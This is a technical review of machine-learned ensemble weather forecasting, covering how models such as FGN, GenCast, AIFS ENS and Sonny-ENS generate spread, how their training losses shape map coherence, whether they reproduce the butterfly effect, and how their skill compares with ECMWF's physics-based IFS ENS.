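NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3 (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) receives its randomness as extra input maps, generated by several random processes on the sphere, each with its own distance and time scale. The maps are smooth and change gradually from one step to the next, much like the three patterns of SPPT. The network has no layers that standardise its internal values, because its developers consider absolute sizes important in physics. It also forecasts the next state rather than the change, which they found better at preventing a build-up of small-scale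 errors. They trained it with 16 members.

The simplest source of randomness is dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero. Developers normally use it only in training, to stop the network from relying too heavily on any one value. Leaving it on during forecasting makes each run give a different result. In *U-Cast*, Rühling Cachay, Watson-Parris and Yu (2026) applied this to a U-Net, a standard image-processing network. They first trained it to minimize the absolute error of single forecasts, then briefly on the CRPS with dropout on.

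*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) uses the same idea with a much smaller network, which has 69 million parameters, compared with 895 million in each of U-Cast's four networks. It works on a 1.5-degree grid in 12-hour steps. The network was trained in three stages: first on the error of a single forecast, then on the fair CRPS of two members that differ only in their dropout, and finally on forecasts of one to three days. The last stage produced three networks, each of which makes 17 members. All 51 members start from the same ERA5 state. At every step, dropout sets a new random tenth of the values it is applied to to zero.

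According to Cheon, earlier weather ensembles that relied on dropout or on several networks had too little spread. U-Cast and Sonny-ENS use the same sources of randomness, which suggests that the training score matters more than the source.

### Which ingredients matter

The best evidence for the method itself comes from a small version of FGN. Google DeepMind built it with the same network size and 12-hour step as GenCast and with a nearly identical design. The table shows its advantage in CRPS over GenCast, averaged over variables, heights and lead times, and how much other ingredients added:

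| Version of FGN | Average improvement over GenCast | Share of cases as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| One network, same size and step as GenCast, trained on single steps | 2.7% | 91% |
| The same, also trained on forecasts of up to eight steps | 4.0% | 99.8% |
| Full version: four larger networks, six-hour steps | 6.5% | 99.9% |

Training on the CRPS therefore matched diffusion without a larger network. Multi-step training increased the improvement by about half. The last row combines three changes, so it does not show how much each one contributed.

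Cheon's tests separate some of them. Each figure is the increase in CRPS on 2019 data after one change to Sonny-ENS:

| Change | Increase in CRPS |
|---|---|
| Network with 21 million parameters instead of 69 million | 5.2% |
| No multi-step training | 2.8% |
| One network instead of three | 0.8% |
| Less weight on 10 m wind in multi-step training | 0.6% |

Network size had the largest effect, and using several networks had a small effect. Without multi-step training, the forecasts also drifted in the tropics, where the ensemble-mean error in 500 hPa height was 146% higher at day 15.

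Google DeepMind found that multi-step training also made FGN more stable. About 0.1% of forecasts from the version trained on single steps had become physically impossible by day 15, but the researchers found no such forecasts after multi-step training.

Some choices that have little to do with probability also affect the error. In the single-forecast stage, replacing Cheon's optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, with a more common one raised the error by 3.3%. Giving the network two past states instead of one raised it by 1.5%, although GenCast's developers had found that two worked better.

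None of these tests shows which kind of randomness is best, because the models also differ in their networks, grids and data, any of which could explain a difference in score.

### Why the members are coherent maps

The CRPS has an apparent flaw as a training loss. It scores each place separately, so it does not check whether the values in one member fit together. Take again the 40 hPa storm that is equally likely to reach A or B. Here are three networks that all give each place a 50% chance of a storm:

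| How the network draws its members | Fair CRPS at A plus fair CRPS at B | Fair CRPS of the average over A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A storm at A or at B | 20 | 0 |
| A storm or none at A, and independently at B | 20 | 2.5 |
| Storms at both places or at neither | 20 | 10 |

Only the first network is right, since there is always exactly one storm, but all three get the same score when each place is scored separately. Bonev and colleagues note more generally that an ensemble of physically impossible maps can minimise the CRPS at every point.

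FGN's developers argue that their network can't easily produce maps that are right at each place but wrong in how the places are related. Its output for one step is about 87 million numbers, and all the variation between members comes from 32 random numbers that act in the same way everywhere, so the network can't draw the weather at one place independently of the weather at another. They suggest, as an intuition rather than a guarantee, that the easiest way to get every place right is then to learn how the places are related.

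The argument rules out the second network in the table but not the third. The score would be the same whether a single random number decided between a storm at A and a storm at B or between two storms and none. The difference probably comes from how the network computes its forecast. It starts from a state with one storm and applies the same calculations everywhere, so a small change in its weights is more likely to shift the storm than to duplicate or remove it.

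Multi-step training should also help, because a map with two storms in place of one is a bad starting point for the next step and leads to errors that do worsen the score. But this cannot be the main explanation, because the small version of FGN trained only on single steps also produced coherent maps.

In tests like the one in the last column of the table, Google DeepMind averaged the forecasts over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across and computed the CRPS of the averages. FGN beat GenCast by 8.7% on average, and by 7.5% when the researchers used the highest value in each area instead. GenCast should have had the advantage in these tests because it is trained by diffusion on whole maps. FGN also did better on quantities that combine variables, by 4.8% for 10 m wind speed, which depends on two wind components, and by 7.8% for the height difference between the 300 and 500 hPa surfaces.

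These results are strong evidence that the members are not badly incoherent, but they don't measure coherence alone, because FGN's forecasts for single places are 6.5% better than GenCast's and part of that improvement carries over to the averages.

Some FGN forecasts of humidity high in the atmosphere show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal grid. FGN's developers suspect that using 32 random numbers may constrain the maps slightly too much and create false links between neighbouring points. If so, somewhat more random numbers would help.

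That explanation does not cover AIFS ENS, which draws independent random numbers at each of its 40,320 internal points and still makes realistic members. Their coherence has to come from the processor's layers, which mix information between points, and from multi-step training. Small-scale variation was also harder to control in AIFS-CRPS, as the wiggly contours showed.

### Scoring large and small features separately

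A more direct way to get coherent maps is to change the loss. In the storm example, adding a score for the average over A and B to the separate scores for A and B would give the first network a clearly better total. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, apply this idea to the whole globe. They smooth each map, which leaves the large features, and subtract the smoothed map from the original, which leaves the small ones. The loss is the CRPS of the smoothed maps plus the CRPS of the remainders.

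A test with sine waves demonstrates the problem. The target and the eight members are waves with random starting points, and the members' wavelength can differ from the target's. At any one place, the values of a long wave and a short wave have the same distribution. The ordinary loss is therefore the same whatever the members' wavelength, so training on it could not lead a network to the right one. A loss with three scales is lowest when the wavelengths match.

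Lang and colleagues then trained AIFS-CRPS with a two-scale loss, separating the scales by smoothing over eight grid spacings, or about 250 km. In daily eight-member forecasts for 2019, the scores were practically the same as with the ordinary loss. But the false small-scale variation in the maps was much weaker, especially in smooth fields such as the 500 hPa height. The two-scale loss added very little computation. ECMWF adopted this type of loss for version 2 of AIFS ENS.

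Other developers break the maps into waves on the sphere and score those. NeuralGCM's loss includes a CRPS for each wave up to total wavenumber 80, or wavelengths of about 500 km and longer. FourCastNet 3's loss covers all the wavelengths its grid can represent, because Bonev and colleagues found that NeuralGCM's loss did not control the shorter ones.

ECMWF researchers compared twelve losses in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, using the same small network on a one-degree grid. Every loss that treated scales separately gave more realistic small-scale variation than the ordinary CRPS. Whether the loss separated scales by smoothing maps or by splitting them into waves made little difference. The weight given to each scale mattered more, because small features in a smooth field contribute almost nothing to the total loss unless developers increase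 their weight.

The same study tested the energy score, which replaces the distance between two values at one place with the distance between two whole maps. This should solve the problem in theory, because the score is lowest only when the whole maps have the right distribution. In the storm example, the three networks get 14, 17 and 26, so the right one scores best. In practice, training on the energy score controlled small-scale variation no better than training on the CRPS, and gave somewhat worse forecasts for the tropics. A likely reason is that a map has tens of thousands of points, so a wrong relationship between a few neighbours barely changes the distance between whole maps.

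Applying the energy score to each point and its nearest neighbours, plus a small global term, worked better. Models trained on this local version matched those trained on the CRPS outside the tropics and did slightly better in the tropics. The differences in skill were small overall, so the choice of loss affects how realistic the maps look more than how accurate they are. Larger networks, longer training or finer grids could change this result.

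All twelve losses score each variable separately, so they do not measure whether the wind in a member fits its pressure field, as it must in the real atmosphere. FGN's results for wind speed and height differences suggest that a network can learn such relationships anyway, but ECMWF's user guide says that AIFS ENS is unlikely to be as physically consistent as the physics-based model.

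## What the spread of a learned ensemble represents

IFS ENS has separate perturbations for initial and model uncertainty, so ECMWF can switch one off and measure what the other contributes. In a learned ensemble, all of the spread can come from random numbers inside the network, and training does not assign them to either kind of uncertainty. This affects how a centre should start the members and whether researchers can learn anything about the atmosphere from how they diverge.

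### One source of randomness for two uncertainties

NeuralGCM's ensemble, FourCastNet 3 and Sonny-ENS each start all their members from a single analysis. In a physics-based ensemble, this would leave out the uncertainty in the initial conditions. Couairon and colleagues argue that a learned ensemble can still include it. Training pairs each analysis with the weather that followed, and every analysis contains errors. The outcomes that follow similar analyses therefore differ partly because of those errors, and a network that reproduces the range of outcomes also reproduces the errors' contribution to it.

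Suppose that by day 1 the errors in the analysis cause a typical temperature error of 0.6 degrees, and that everything else the network cannot know, such as detail too fine for its grid, adds an independent error of 0.8 degrees. The total is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1 degree. The spread then depends on where the members start, both in training and in the forecast:

| Start in training | Start in the forecast | Spread from the starts | Spread from the noise | Total spread |
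|---|---|---|---|---|
| One analysis | One analysis | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| One analysis | Perturbed states | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| Perturbed states | Perturbed states | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Perturbed states | One analysis | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

AIFS-CRPS matches the second row, where initial uncertainty is counted twice and the spread is 17% too large. Lang and colleagues write that training from perturbed states should in principle keep initial uncertainty out of the noise. But they caution that the perturbations are imperfect and that perturbed states can have different properties from the unperturbed analysis, which might harm forecasts of many steps. Alexe and colleagues describe an earlier one-degree version that was trained from perturbed ERA5 states, but they did not compare it with one trained from a single analysis.

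A network that receives one analysis and represents both uncertainties through noise can learn how large analysis errors usually are in a given kind of weather, but not how large they are today. If a satellite fails, the 50 analyses of the EDA diverge over the ocean, but the spread of an ensemble started from one analysis does not reflect this added uncertainty. Couairon and colleagues accept that perturbed initial conditions provide extra information of this kind.

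Training on single steps can also count analysis errors repeatedly. If the real temperature stays constant and each analysis has an independent error of 0.5 degrees, two analyses typically differ by 0.71 degrees, whether they are one step or ten steps apart. A network trained on single steps adds that much scatter at every step, so the total reaches 2.2 degrees after ten. The effect is smaller in practice because real analysis errors persist from one analysis to the next, and training on multi-step forecasts penalises it. Repeated counting may be one reason why GenCast, which Google DeepMind trained only on single steps, mostly had too much spread in a comparison by Bonev and colleagues. They attribute the difference between GenCast and their own model to the training objective.

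### Tests with and without perturbed starts

The most direct test was done on GenCast. Couairon and colleagues say that EDA perturbations improved its skill by less than 1%, and they decided that their own model did not need the perturbations.

An ensemble can have the right spread on average without perturbed initial conditions. In Cheon's tests of Sonny-ENS, the spread-error ratio averaged 0.99 over days 1 to 10 in both 2020 and 2022. Cheon started these forecasts from ERA5, the model's training data, and also scored them against it. When Cheon started the model from ECMWF's operational analysis instead, the CRPS rose by 8.8 to 13.9% at day 1, but by less than 1.5% after day 10. The model learned its noise from ERA5, so the noise does not account for differences between the two analysis systems.

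The spread of FourCastNet 3 matched its error less closely. It was slightly too large at first, too small between about 24 and 200 hours, and then approached the error. Bonev and colleagues suggest that the model had less spread than IFS ENS early on because it lacked initial perturbations, and that bred vectors might help.

AIFS-CRPS had the opposite problem in forecasts from February to September 2024. Outside the tropics, its spread was larger than its error for several variables, most visibly the height of the 500 hPa surface, and the two matched less closely than in IFS ENS. Lang and colleagues think the singular vectors are the likely cause. ECMWF sized them to give IFS ENS enough spread, but AIFS-CRPS has a much smaller error and probably doesn't need the extra spread. In first tests, changing the size of the initial perturbations made the ensemble more reliable.

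This does not settle whether double counting contributes, because double counting would also produce too much spread, and smaller initial perturbations would reduce that spread too. Running the same network from a single analysis would help separate the explanations. If the spread still matched the error, that would show that the noise already covers the initial uncertainty.

*Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) examines the direction of the spread as well as its size. The differences among 50 members can cover only about 50 of the enormous number of directions in which a forecast can be wrong. The study measured how well the error of the ensemble mean lined up with the directions the members covered, using forecasts from July and August 2025. Both AIFS ENS and IFS ENS had some skill at capturing the direction of the error, but almost none at the start of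 the forecast. The starting perturbations therefore reveal little about the particular error in that day's analysis, even if their size is right.

The two ensembles spread in different directions, but they were more similar to each other than to the artificial ensembles the study used as a baseline. Because AIFS ENS starts from IFS ENS states, the study could not determine how much of AIFS ENS's skill comes from the network.

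Researchers can control the starting error exactly in the Lorenz '96 system, a small set of equations in which slow variables represent large-scale weather and fast ones represent small-scale processes. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) trained random replacements for the fast variables. The spread of its 50-member ensembles, run from 100 starts, was similar whether the starting values were exact or contained random errors. Noise trained this way therefore does not necessarily respond to a worse starting state.

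### What happens to tiny errors

An ensemble can have a reliable total spread even if the differences between its members do not grow as they do in the atmosphere. In high-resolution physics-based models, very small differences first grow in thunderstorms, where they scramble the cloud pattern within 6 to 12 hours. The differences are then spread by gravity waves and the outflow at cloud tops, and finally grow into differences between whole weather systems. This fast growth from small scales is the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead any forecast can reach.

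Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested Pangu-Weather against ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. They started five members from ECMWF's analysis for 26 June 2021, a day with strong thunderstorms over North America, and added EDA perturbations either at full size or at a thousandth of it. The finest version of ICON had a 2.5 km grid, which can represent thunderstorms directly. They measured spread by the difference kinetic energy, the variance of the two horizontal wind components across the members:

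$$\text{DKE} = \text{var}(u)+\text{var}(v)$$

With the tiny perturbations, this variance grew about 100,000-fold in ICON in the first 12 hours, so the wind differences grew about 300-fold. In Pangu-Weather, the variance only tripled in three days and ended about 100,000 times smaller than ICON's.

With full-size perturbations, the two models gave much more similar results. ICON's variance after three days was 1.9 times Pangu-Weather's, so Pangu-Weather's spread was 27% smaller, mainly because its variance fell on the first day. The two models' maps of where the spread had developed had a correlation of 0.56. Shrinking the perturbations changed ICON's map almost completely but barely changed Pangu-Weather's, so errors of any size grew at the same slow rate in the learned model.

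Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, repeated the experiment with six learned or partly learned models. They gave every GenCast member the same random noise so that only the starting states differed. Pangu-Weather and Aurora again showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM showed some, but unlike the growth in ICON, it was not related to where rain fell. In FourCastNet 2 and NeuralGCM, it disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on CPUs instead of GPUs. They concluded that the growth came from numerical noise, probably because low-precision arithmetic on GPUs causes rounding errors larger than the perturbations.

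They also ran each model for 45 days with ten sizes of perturbation, except for the finest version of ICON, which needed too much computation. ICON's forecasts stayed useful for steadily longer as the starting errors were reduced to about 10% of their present size. Further reductions helped less, and the limit was 12 to 13 days. Pangu-Weather and Aurora had no such limit. If the variance doubles about once a day whatever its size, making the starting errors a thousand times smaller, and so their variance a million times smaller, would keep the forecast useful for about 20 more days.

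Both studies used a single start date and five members, because the 2.5 km runs took 1.3 million processor-core hours. But the differences are so large, and appear in so many models, that another date is unlikely to reverse the result. The reference is also a model, although several physics-based studies also show the fast growth.

### Why the fast growth is missing

Selz and Craig (2026) argue that the training data explain why the network barely responds to tiny perturbations. The analyses contain errors about a thousand times larger than the perturbations in the test, so the data have no examples of how such a small difference develops. A network trained on squared error learns the average outcome over all the real states consistent with a given analysis. Two almost identical analyses are consistent with almost the same set of states, so the network gives almost the same forecast for both.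 By the same argument, a network with random noise as an input learns to represent initial uncertainty through that noise, but this network has no noise and can only average over the uncertainty.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame a different property of the data: even error-free analyses leave out small, fast processes. The researchers trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss on a Lorenz '96 system with eight slow and 256 fast variables. Some networks were trained on only the slow variables and others on all of them, at intervals of one, five or ten solver steps. The data came from the equations, with no observations or assimilation.

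The networks trained on slow variables at long intervals forecast those variables well, but differences between members grew slowly. The networks trained on the complete data reproduced the fast growth, but their errors in the slow variables were about seven times larger. So the fast growth can disappear even when the training data contain no errors. Blurring is unlikely to be the main cause, since networks trained on squared error reproduced the growth when the data were complete.

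Hassanzadeh and colleagues then used the four published Pangu-Weather networks, which step forward 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours at a time. With 24-hour steps, tiny differences grew slowly and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, tiny differences grew much faster, as in ICON, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The researchers conclude that a learned model forecasts well partly because it learns the average effect of small processes on large ones without the error growth that those processes cause.

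The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence than the Lorenz '96 one. Growth in the one-hour network was not necessarily fastest where it rained, and at the smallest scales the network's spread exceeded what is physically possible. A forecast in one-hour steps also takes 24 times as many steps as one in 24-hour steps, so the network's errors can build up more. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the growth only "butterfly-like".

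The two explanations are compatible, because ERA5 is both coarse and imperfect, but they suggest different remedies. If errors in the data are the main problem, a finer reanalysis will not solve it. Selz and Craig (2026) propose training on physics-based ensembles started from tiny perturbations, but they expect such a network to work only for perturbations of that size. If missing processes are the main problem, finer data should help, though it may reduce forecast skill.

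### Spread and energy in full-size ensembles

The members of an operational ensemble differ much more at the start than those in these tests. Chen and colleagues compared the 500 hPa wind in IFS ENS with that in AIFS ENS, FourCastNet 3, GenCast and NeuralGCM's ensemble over five days, using 50 members of each. The comparison uses only one start date, again 26 June 2021, so it cannot show how the models behave on average.

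At wavelengths of about 4,000 km and more, GenCast had about as much spread as IFS ENS from its first output. The other three learned models had less at first, but their spread caught up after about 12 hours and then grew at the same rate. The learned models started from ERA5, so noise inside the network was enough to produce the large-scale spread that IFS ENS gets from its starting perturbations and random physics.

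At wavelengths of about 400 km, the spread in IFS ENS was already saturated, meaning that the members differed as much as unrelated weather would. AIFS ENS, GenCast and FourCastNet 3 had similar spread from the first output. NeuralGCM had less than a tenth as much variance, and it did not grow. Chen and colleagues conclude that learned models struggle to reproduce the fast initial growth of small-scale spread, but at this scale only the NeuralGCM result supports that, because the spread in the other models was already saturated. NeuralGCM's grid of about 1.4 degrees can barely represent waves that short, and the part of its training loss that scores waves leaves out wavelengths below about 500 km.

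The models differed more clearly in the energy of their individual members. In IFS ENS, the wind lost energy at small scales over the five days and gained it at the largest ones. At small scales, NeuralGCM lost less energy than IFS ENS, FourCastNet 3 showed little consistent change, and AIFS ENS and GenCast gained energy. Chen and colleagues suspect that the learned models differ because of the kind of noise they use. AIFS ENS and GenCast start from noise that is unrelated from one point to the next, whereas NeuralGCM and FourCastNet 3 use smooth random fields.

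IFS ENS is an imperfect reference because re-centring gave its members too much small-scale variance at the start, which then decayed. Some of the energy loss may come from this decay rather than from a transfer to larger scales. But Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues found the same loss in ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, which starts without perturbations. Their study of GenCast covers forecasts throughout 2021, so it is much stronger evidence than a study of one date.

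According to *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, a post about the study by Kim and colleagues, GenCast's spread grows realistically at the scale of high- and low-pressure systems, but below about 400 km the energy of its members rises during the forecast instead of falling. The researchers also split the wind into a rotating part and a part that flows together or apart. These differ in strength at small scales in the real atmosphere, but in GenCast they became equal, as they would in random noise. The edges of the jet stream, which are sharp in ERA5, were speckled in GenCast. Four versions of GenCast and AIFS ENS all had the same flat pattern of small-scale energy.

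Sonny-ENS has a similar excess. By day 10, its 500 hPa height and 10 m wind have 31% more variation than ERA5 at its smallest scales. In forecasts of Cyclone Tauktae in May 2021, *MAUSAM* (2025) found that GenCast's spread was reasonable early on, but by day 15 it was distributed across scales differently from the spread of IFS ENS.

These studies show that some of the small-scale spread in learned ensembles, especially GenCast and AIFS ENS, is probably leftover noise rather than alternative possible weather. They do not test the butterfly effect in Selz and Craig's sense, because the differences between members are far too large.

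### Where spread grows in Sonny-ENS

Large-scale spread can follow the weather even if the noise has no physical basis. Cheon tested this on one of Sonny-ENS's three networks, whose only randomness is dropout. He ran eight members for three days from each of 121 dates in 2019. To find where the noise enters, he trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values into simpler components, and measured how much those components differed between members after the first step.

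The noise entered mainly in the tropics, where it caused 3.8 times as much variance within 20 degrees of the equator as it did poleward of 45 degrees. But the spread grew elsewhere. Between 12 hours and three days, the spread of the 500 hPa height grew only 1.5-fold at the equator, but 2.6-fold at about 30°N and 4.2-fold at about 50°N. Cheon compared this with the Eady growth rate, a standard estimate of how fast mid-latitude storms develop:

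$$\sigma = 0.31\,\frac{f}{N}\left|\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\right|$$

Here $f$ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, $N$ measures how strongly the air resists vertical movement, and the last factor is the change of wind with height. The map of spread growth had a correlation of 0.91 with the map of this rate and −0.81 with the map of where the noise entered.

The network must have learned from past weather to amplify differences in the storm tracks, because its training includes no explicit instruction to do so. The pattern resembles that of IFS ENS, where random physics adds the most spread in the tropics and singular vectors grow in the storm tracks. It also agrees with Selz and Craig's finding that learned models represent the growth of full-size errors fairly well.

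The 0.91 describes where spread grows on average, which is easier to predict than which days have unusually large spread. Cheon also tried to predict how far the spread on day 3 departed from its usual value at each place. For the 500 hPa height, the spread at 12 hours explained 1.2% of the variance in these departures. Adding the Eady rate raised this only to 1.6%, and adding 100 of the autoencoder's components raised it to 4.6%. Storm-track physics therefore accounts for where spread grows on average, but not for most of the day-to-day changes in spread that make an ensemble useful.

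### What this means for users and researchers

A user who needs only reliable probabilities, such as a grid operator, does not need to know which uncertainty the noise represents. The missing butterfly effect is not a problem for them yet, because it matters only once starting errors fall to roughly 10 to 20% of their current size. Selz and Craig (2026) name possible exceptions, such as widespread thunderstorms over a continent or a tropical cyclone turning into a mid-latitude storm, in which small errors may spread to large scales much faster. A user who faces these situations should check reliability for them separately.

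Small-scale noise matters more to someone who uses differences between neighbouring points, for example to find turbulence at the edge of the jet stream. Averaging the forecast over a few hundred kilometres would remove much of the noise, but it would also blur the real edges.

Researchers cannot directly use a learned ensemble's spread to estimate how much better observations would improve forecasts. If all the members start from the same analysis, the noise that makes them differ stays as large as it was in training even when the analysis improves, so the spread would be too large until developers retrained the network on the better analyses. A centre that starts its members from perturbed states can shrink those perturbations, but the noise still accounts for part of the initial uncertainty, and that part does not shrink.

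Selz and Craig (2026) consider physics-based models more reliable for research on the limits of predictability. Learned models are better suited to studying how errors of today's size grow in the storm tracks, because they broadly agree with physics-based models there and a researcher can run thousands of members.

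## How the two kinds of ensemble compare in skill

Learned ensembles are now better than IFS ENS at forecasting the large-scale weather, near-ground temperature and tropical cyclone tracks. IFS ENS is still better at forecasting near-ground wind, cyclone strength and the frequency of very heavy rain. The size of each lead depends on which version of IFS ENS a study used, which data it treated as the truth, and the grid on which it scored the forecasts.

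### The headline results

Most comparisons count the targets on which one ensemble outperforms another, where a target is one variable at one height and lead time, such as temperature at 850 hPa on day 5. Price and colleagues tested GenCast on 2019 and found it better than IFS ENS on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Cheon ran a similar test of Sonny-ENS in November 2026, with 700 start times in 2022 and 570 targets. He also compared Sonny-ENS with the versions of GenCast and FGN that start from ECMWF's operational analyses.

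| Learned ensemble | Year | Truth | Scoring grid | Members (learned, IFS ENS) | Result against IFS ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenCast | 2019 | Each system's own analysis | 0.25° | 50, 50 | Better on 97.2% of targets |
| Sonny-ENS | 2022 | ERA5 | 1.5° | 51, 50 | Better on 96% of targets, CRPS 8.3% lower |
| GenCast, operational version | 2022 | ERA5 | 1.5° | 56, 50 | CRPS about 6% lower |
| FGN | 2022 | ERA5 | 1.5° | 64, 50 | CRPS about 14% lower |

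The last two results follow from Cheon's figures for the gaps between the learned models. Averaged over seven variables and days 1 to 10, FGN's CRPS was 6.3% lower than that of Sonny-ENS, which was 2.2% lower than GenCast's. The different numbers of members hardly affect the comparison, because Cheon used the fair CRPS.

The share of targets on which a model does better is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a lead of 0.1% counts as much as a lead of 20% and neighbouring targets are almost the same test. A model that forecasts the 500 hPa height well on day 5 usually does so on day 5.5 too. The average reduction in CRPS is more informative. For Sonny-ENS it ranged from 4.2% for the west–east wind at 10 m to 16.8% for temperature 2 m above the ground, and was 5.1% for the 500 hPa height.

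### The age of the baseline

In all these tests IFS ENS ran on its old 18 km grid, with SPPT as its random physics. The 9 km grid of June 2023 improved most upper-air scores by 1 to 3%. The next upgrade, Cycle 49r1 of November 2024, brought in SPP. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that this upgrade improved medium-range scores outside the tropics by several percent, the largest gain in upper-air ensemble scores from a single upgrade since 2011. The upgrade also reduced the number of large errors in 2 m temperature and 10 m wind by about 10%.

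If the two upgrades together lowered the upper-air CRPS by about 5%, they would cancel Sonny-ENS's lead for the 500 hPa height but leave FGN with most of its 14% lead. This estimate slightly understates the learned models' advantage, because part of the improvement came from better analyses, which the learned models also start from.

### AIFS ENS against the 9 km ensemble

ECMWF has compared its own two ensembles directly. When AIFS ENS became operational, ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models, including for surface temperature. Haiden and Chevallier put the typical reduction in medium-range errors at 5 to 15% for most variables, both near the surface and higher in the atmosphere.

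The most detailed test comes from Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*. They scored 207 forecasts started between 20 October 2025 and 12 May 2026, with 50 members of each ensemble. IFS ENS ran Cycle 49r1 at 9 km, and AIFS ENS ran on a grid of about 28 km. AIFS ENS was clearly better for temperature and wind throughout the troposphere. The gain was largest in the tropics, where its forecasts stayed useful for up to two days longer. AIFS ENS was also substantially better for 2 m temperature at weather stations, especially in the first week, though the gain was smaller over Europe.

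The spread of AIFS ENS for 500 hPa wind was much too large at short lead times, as in the research version, but after about day 10 it matched the error better than the spread of IFS ENS did.

Polichtchouk and colleagues also built a hybrid ensemble, which shows where the learned model's advantage lies. They added a term to the equations of IFS ENS that pulls each member towards a matching learned member:

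$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t} = \ldots - \frac{X - X_{\text{learned}}}{\tau}$$

Here $X$ is the temperature (adjusted for humidity) or the rotation of the wind, and $\tau$ is 12 hours. The term acts only below the stratosphere and on waves longer than about 2,000 km, so the physics-based model still produces all the smaller features. The learned members came from a coarse version of AIFS ENS with a grid of about 120 km. With this change alone, IFS ENS scored nearly as well as AIFS ENS in the upper air. Most of the learned model's upper-air lead therefore comes from the largest weather patterns, which a coarse network can forecast.

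ECMWF upgraded both ensembles in May 2026, as these tests ended. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) notes that the upgrades call for a new comparison once enough forecasts are available. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* scores learned and physics-based models every day, so users can track the rankings as models change. Rankings can also drift when the learned models themselves are not upgraded. In October 2025, ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and several other learned models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. The committee gave no cause, but one possible cause is ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade, which changed the analyses that these models start from.

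### What counts as the truth

Studies score forecasts by treating ERA5, the operational analysis or station observations as the truth. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model on a 31 km grid, while the operational analysis has a 9 km grid. If a valley floor lies 300 m below the average height of its 31 km box, the finer model will correctly make the valley about 2 degrees warmer, but a score against ERA5 will count the difference as an error. Studies often avoid this problem by scoring each system against its own analysis, as Price and colleagues did.

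Cheon scored every ensemble against ERA5. Sonny-ENS was also trained on ERA5 and started from it, and IFS ENS had neither advantage. Sonny-ENS loses skill when it starts from the operational analysis instead, as described in the previous section. This loss is larger on day 1 than its average lead over IFS ENS, but very small after day 10. Scoring against ERA5 therefore probably explains much of the lead in the first days but little of it later.

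Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that the choice of dataset used as truth can even reverse the ranking of forecasts. They compared forecasts of 2 m temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead on a 0.25° grid, from IFS ENS, FGN and the operational version of GenCast. They counted a heat record whenever the temperature exceeded the highest ERA5 value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. ERA5 had 622,799 such records in 2022 and the operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

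Both learned ensembles forecast these records better than IFS ENS when scored against the operational analysis. Against ERA5, the results were mixed, and IFS ENS gave better probabilities for records at 72 hours. In 2020, a GenCast version trained only on ERA5 clearly beat IFS ENS when scored against ERA5 but had the worst scores of all against the operational analysis. Each network had learned the peculiarities of its training data, and part of its measured skill came from reproducing them.

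Station measurements are a fairer test, although both analyses also use them. Wessel and colleagues repeated the comparison at 5,778 stations, and the learned ensembles still scored better, but by less. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. At 72 hours, FGN's Brier score for heat records was 24% better than that of IFS ENS against the operational analysis and 10% better against stations. The hybrid ensemble's improvement over IFS ENS in near-surface variables was also smaller against stations, typically 1 to 3%, compared with up to 15% against the analysis.

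One forecast's lead over another can be smaller at stations than on a grid even when both measurements are correct. Suppose two forecasts have squared errors of 1.0 and 0.8 against the true average over a grid box, a gap of 20%. If the station differs from the box average in a way that neither forecast can predict, and this adds 1.0 to both errors, they become 2.0 and 1.8, and the gap shrinks to 10%.

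### Wind at weather stations

IFS ENS forecasts wind 10 m above the ground more skilfully than AIFS ENS. Kocsis and Baran compared 50 members of each ensemble at 9,246 stations, scoring forecasts for 1 to 15 days ahead from 13 September to 30 November 2025. The CRPS of AIFS ENS was about 4% worse than that of IFS ENS at every lead time. Both ensembles had too little spread, and AIFS ENS had less. Polichtchouk and colleagues also found IFS ENS substantially better for this variable, and both groups suggest that the finer grid of IFS ENS is a likely reason.

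Both ensembles had a worse CRPS than a forecast made from the last 50 measurements at each station. A station on an exposed hilltop is windier than the average of its grid box, and this mismatch counts as an error in both ensembles every day.

Statistical correction removes errors of this kind. Kocsis and Baran used ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which replaces the members with a smooth distribution. For wind speed they used a normal distribution cut off at zero, with

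$$\mu = a + b^2\bar f, \qquad \sigma^2 = c^2 + d^2S^2$$

where $\bar f$ is the ensemble mean and $S^2$ the variance of the members. They fitted $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ separately for each station and lead time, by minimising the CRPS over the previous 60 days. The first two numbers correct a station that is always windier or calmer than the forecast, and the other two correct the spread.

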